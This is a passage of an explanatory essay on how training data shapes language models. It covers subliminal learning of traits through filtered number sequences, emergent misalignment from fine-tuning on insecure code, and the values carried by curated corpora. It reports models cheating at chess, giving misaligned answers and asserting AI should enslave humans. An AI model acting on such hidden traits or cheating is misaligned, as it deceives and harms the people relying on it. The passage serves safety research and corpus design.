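Researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the result. After fine-tuning, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. When the numbers came from a teacher that had learned to behave badly, about 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. Students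 also became misaligned when trained on such a teacher's worked solutions to school mathematics problems, even after the researchers had removed every wrong answer and anything that looked suspicious.

In the *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), the researchers looked for traces of the traits in the filtered text. They inspected the most common outputs themselves, asked another model to judge the text, and put the text in a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait that way. None of these methods reliably found anything.

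The best protection against this transfer is that it normally requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, or from very similar models. Cloud and colleagues prove a version of this for a teacher and student with the same starting weights. If a small training step moves the teacher's weights by Δ*ₜ*, and the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher on any text, the student's weights move by some Δ*ₛ* for which Δ*ₛ* · Δ*ₜ* ≥ 0. In other words, the student never moves away from what the teacher learned. A model pretrained from scratch has its own random starting weights, so the proof doesn't cover the usual case of a new model learning from a synthetic corpus.

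Researchers disagree about how widely the effect occurs. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, as developers do in pretraining. It also mostly disappeared when the model's standing instructions changed between training and testing.

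But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find it when they trained all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model. They also found a far weaker effect between models with different starting weights, training text, sizes and designs. They counted how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in a comparison group did. When teacher and student were the same model, this happened in 97% of runs, with a typical increase of 35 percentage points among those runs. When the starting weights and the order of the training text both differed, it happened in 19% of runs, with a typical increase of 0.8 points.

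An effect that small may not matter. But Tang and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies in which preferences passed between different families of models through filtered prose, which is much closer to a synthetic corpus than lists of numbers are. The cause may be different, since prose can contain hints that a filter misses, but a developer would have the same problem.

The traits can also be more serious than a fondness for owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher model to cheat at computer chess and trained a student model on its number sequences. The student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The teacher and student came from the same base model, and the team found that the effect depended a lot on the training setup.

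Automated checks may find some of what people miss. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies, 40–92% of the effect survived in some of their small models. Counting how often each number appeared could have revealed that signal. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents an automated method that searches for a prompt that would explain a dataset, and recovers prompts reflecting the hidden trait. Developers can also test the model that generated the data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that students didn't pick up traits that were hard to produce by steering a model.

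### Narrow lessons with broad effects

A developer can understand every document in a dataset and still be wrong about what it will do to a model. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with answers that contained security flaws. The model wrote insecure code, as they expected, but it also praised Nazi ideology and asserted that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, and the newer GPT-4.1 did so for about half. Weaker models rarely gave such answers, so testing the data on a small, cheap model might not have revealed the problem.

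This is the emergent misalignment that Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI failed to prevent. Any expert could have seen the flaws in the code, but the result surprised even people in the field. The same code did not have this effect when the user in each example asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model learns from the assistant's apparent intentions in the examples as well as from the code.

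That finding is encouraging for anyone who wants to write about harmful subjects with a clear purpose. It also means that a corpus is harder to check, because reviewers would have to judge what each document implies about its writer.

The danger is probably greater in post-training than in pretraining. A study that Betley and colleagues cite found that the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the examples contained insecure code. No sensible corpus would come close to that, but post-training datasets are often narrow. The effect also appeared when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, so it doesn't depend on earlier safety training.

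Developers may learn more by examining the model's internals than by rereading the data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

### From knowing the text to knowing the model

Developers can predict what information a model has learned from a corpus much more easily than they can predict how it will behave. They can search a small corpus thoroughly enough to establish that it never mentions a particular virus, in which case the model is unlikely to be able to give the virus's genetic sequence. Behaviour also depends on the starting weights, the size of the model and the later training, none of which developers can see by reading the corpus.

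A small corpus makes it easier to test the effects of particular documents, which reading alone can't reveal. A developer who suspects that some documents are causing a problem can take them out, train another model and compare the two. With a web-scale corpus, that experiment costs as much as the original training run.

### Whose values would the corpus carry?

*The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* points out that alignment involves deciding where to guide AI systems as well as how. For a deliberately written corpus, the people who write the guidelines have the most influence over that decision, but the hired writers' views also affect the text, as do the generating model's tendencies if the text is synthetic.

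*Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) is a good example because its corpus is easy to inspect. It has about 12 million tokens, which one person could read in four months. Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote research papers as material for making decisions, another model checked the cases, and a record links every training document to its source. The corpus is meant to make models care about the welfare of people, the living world and AI systems together.

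A reader could confirm every fact in this corpus and still object to its aim. Many people don't think AI systems have any welfare to consider. Its makers chose which facts to include in order to produce particular values, although the title suggests that the corpus teaches facts instead of ethics.

Web text overrepresents people who write a lot online, and nobody chose that balance, but it includes writers who disagree with each other about almost everything. A small corpus written to one set of guidelines could easily leave out views that its sponsors dislike, or include only unconvincing versions of them. A model trained on it might then be bad at explaining what half the population thinks.

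Commissioning text from people who disagree would help, and so would publishing the corpus. A company that owns its whole corpus could publish it without getting permission from millions of websites. Critics could then object to particular passages and, if the model was small enough, train their own version without those passages.
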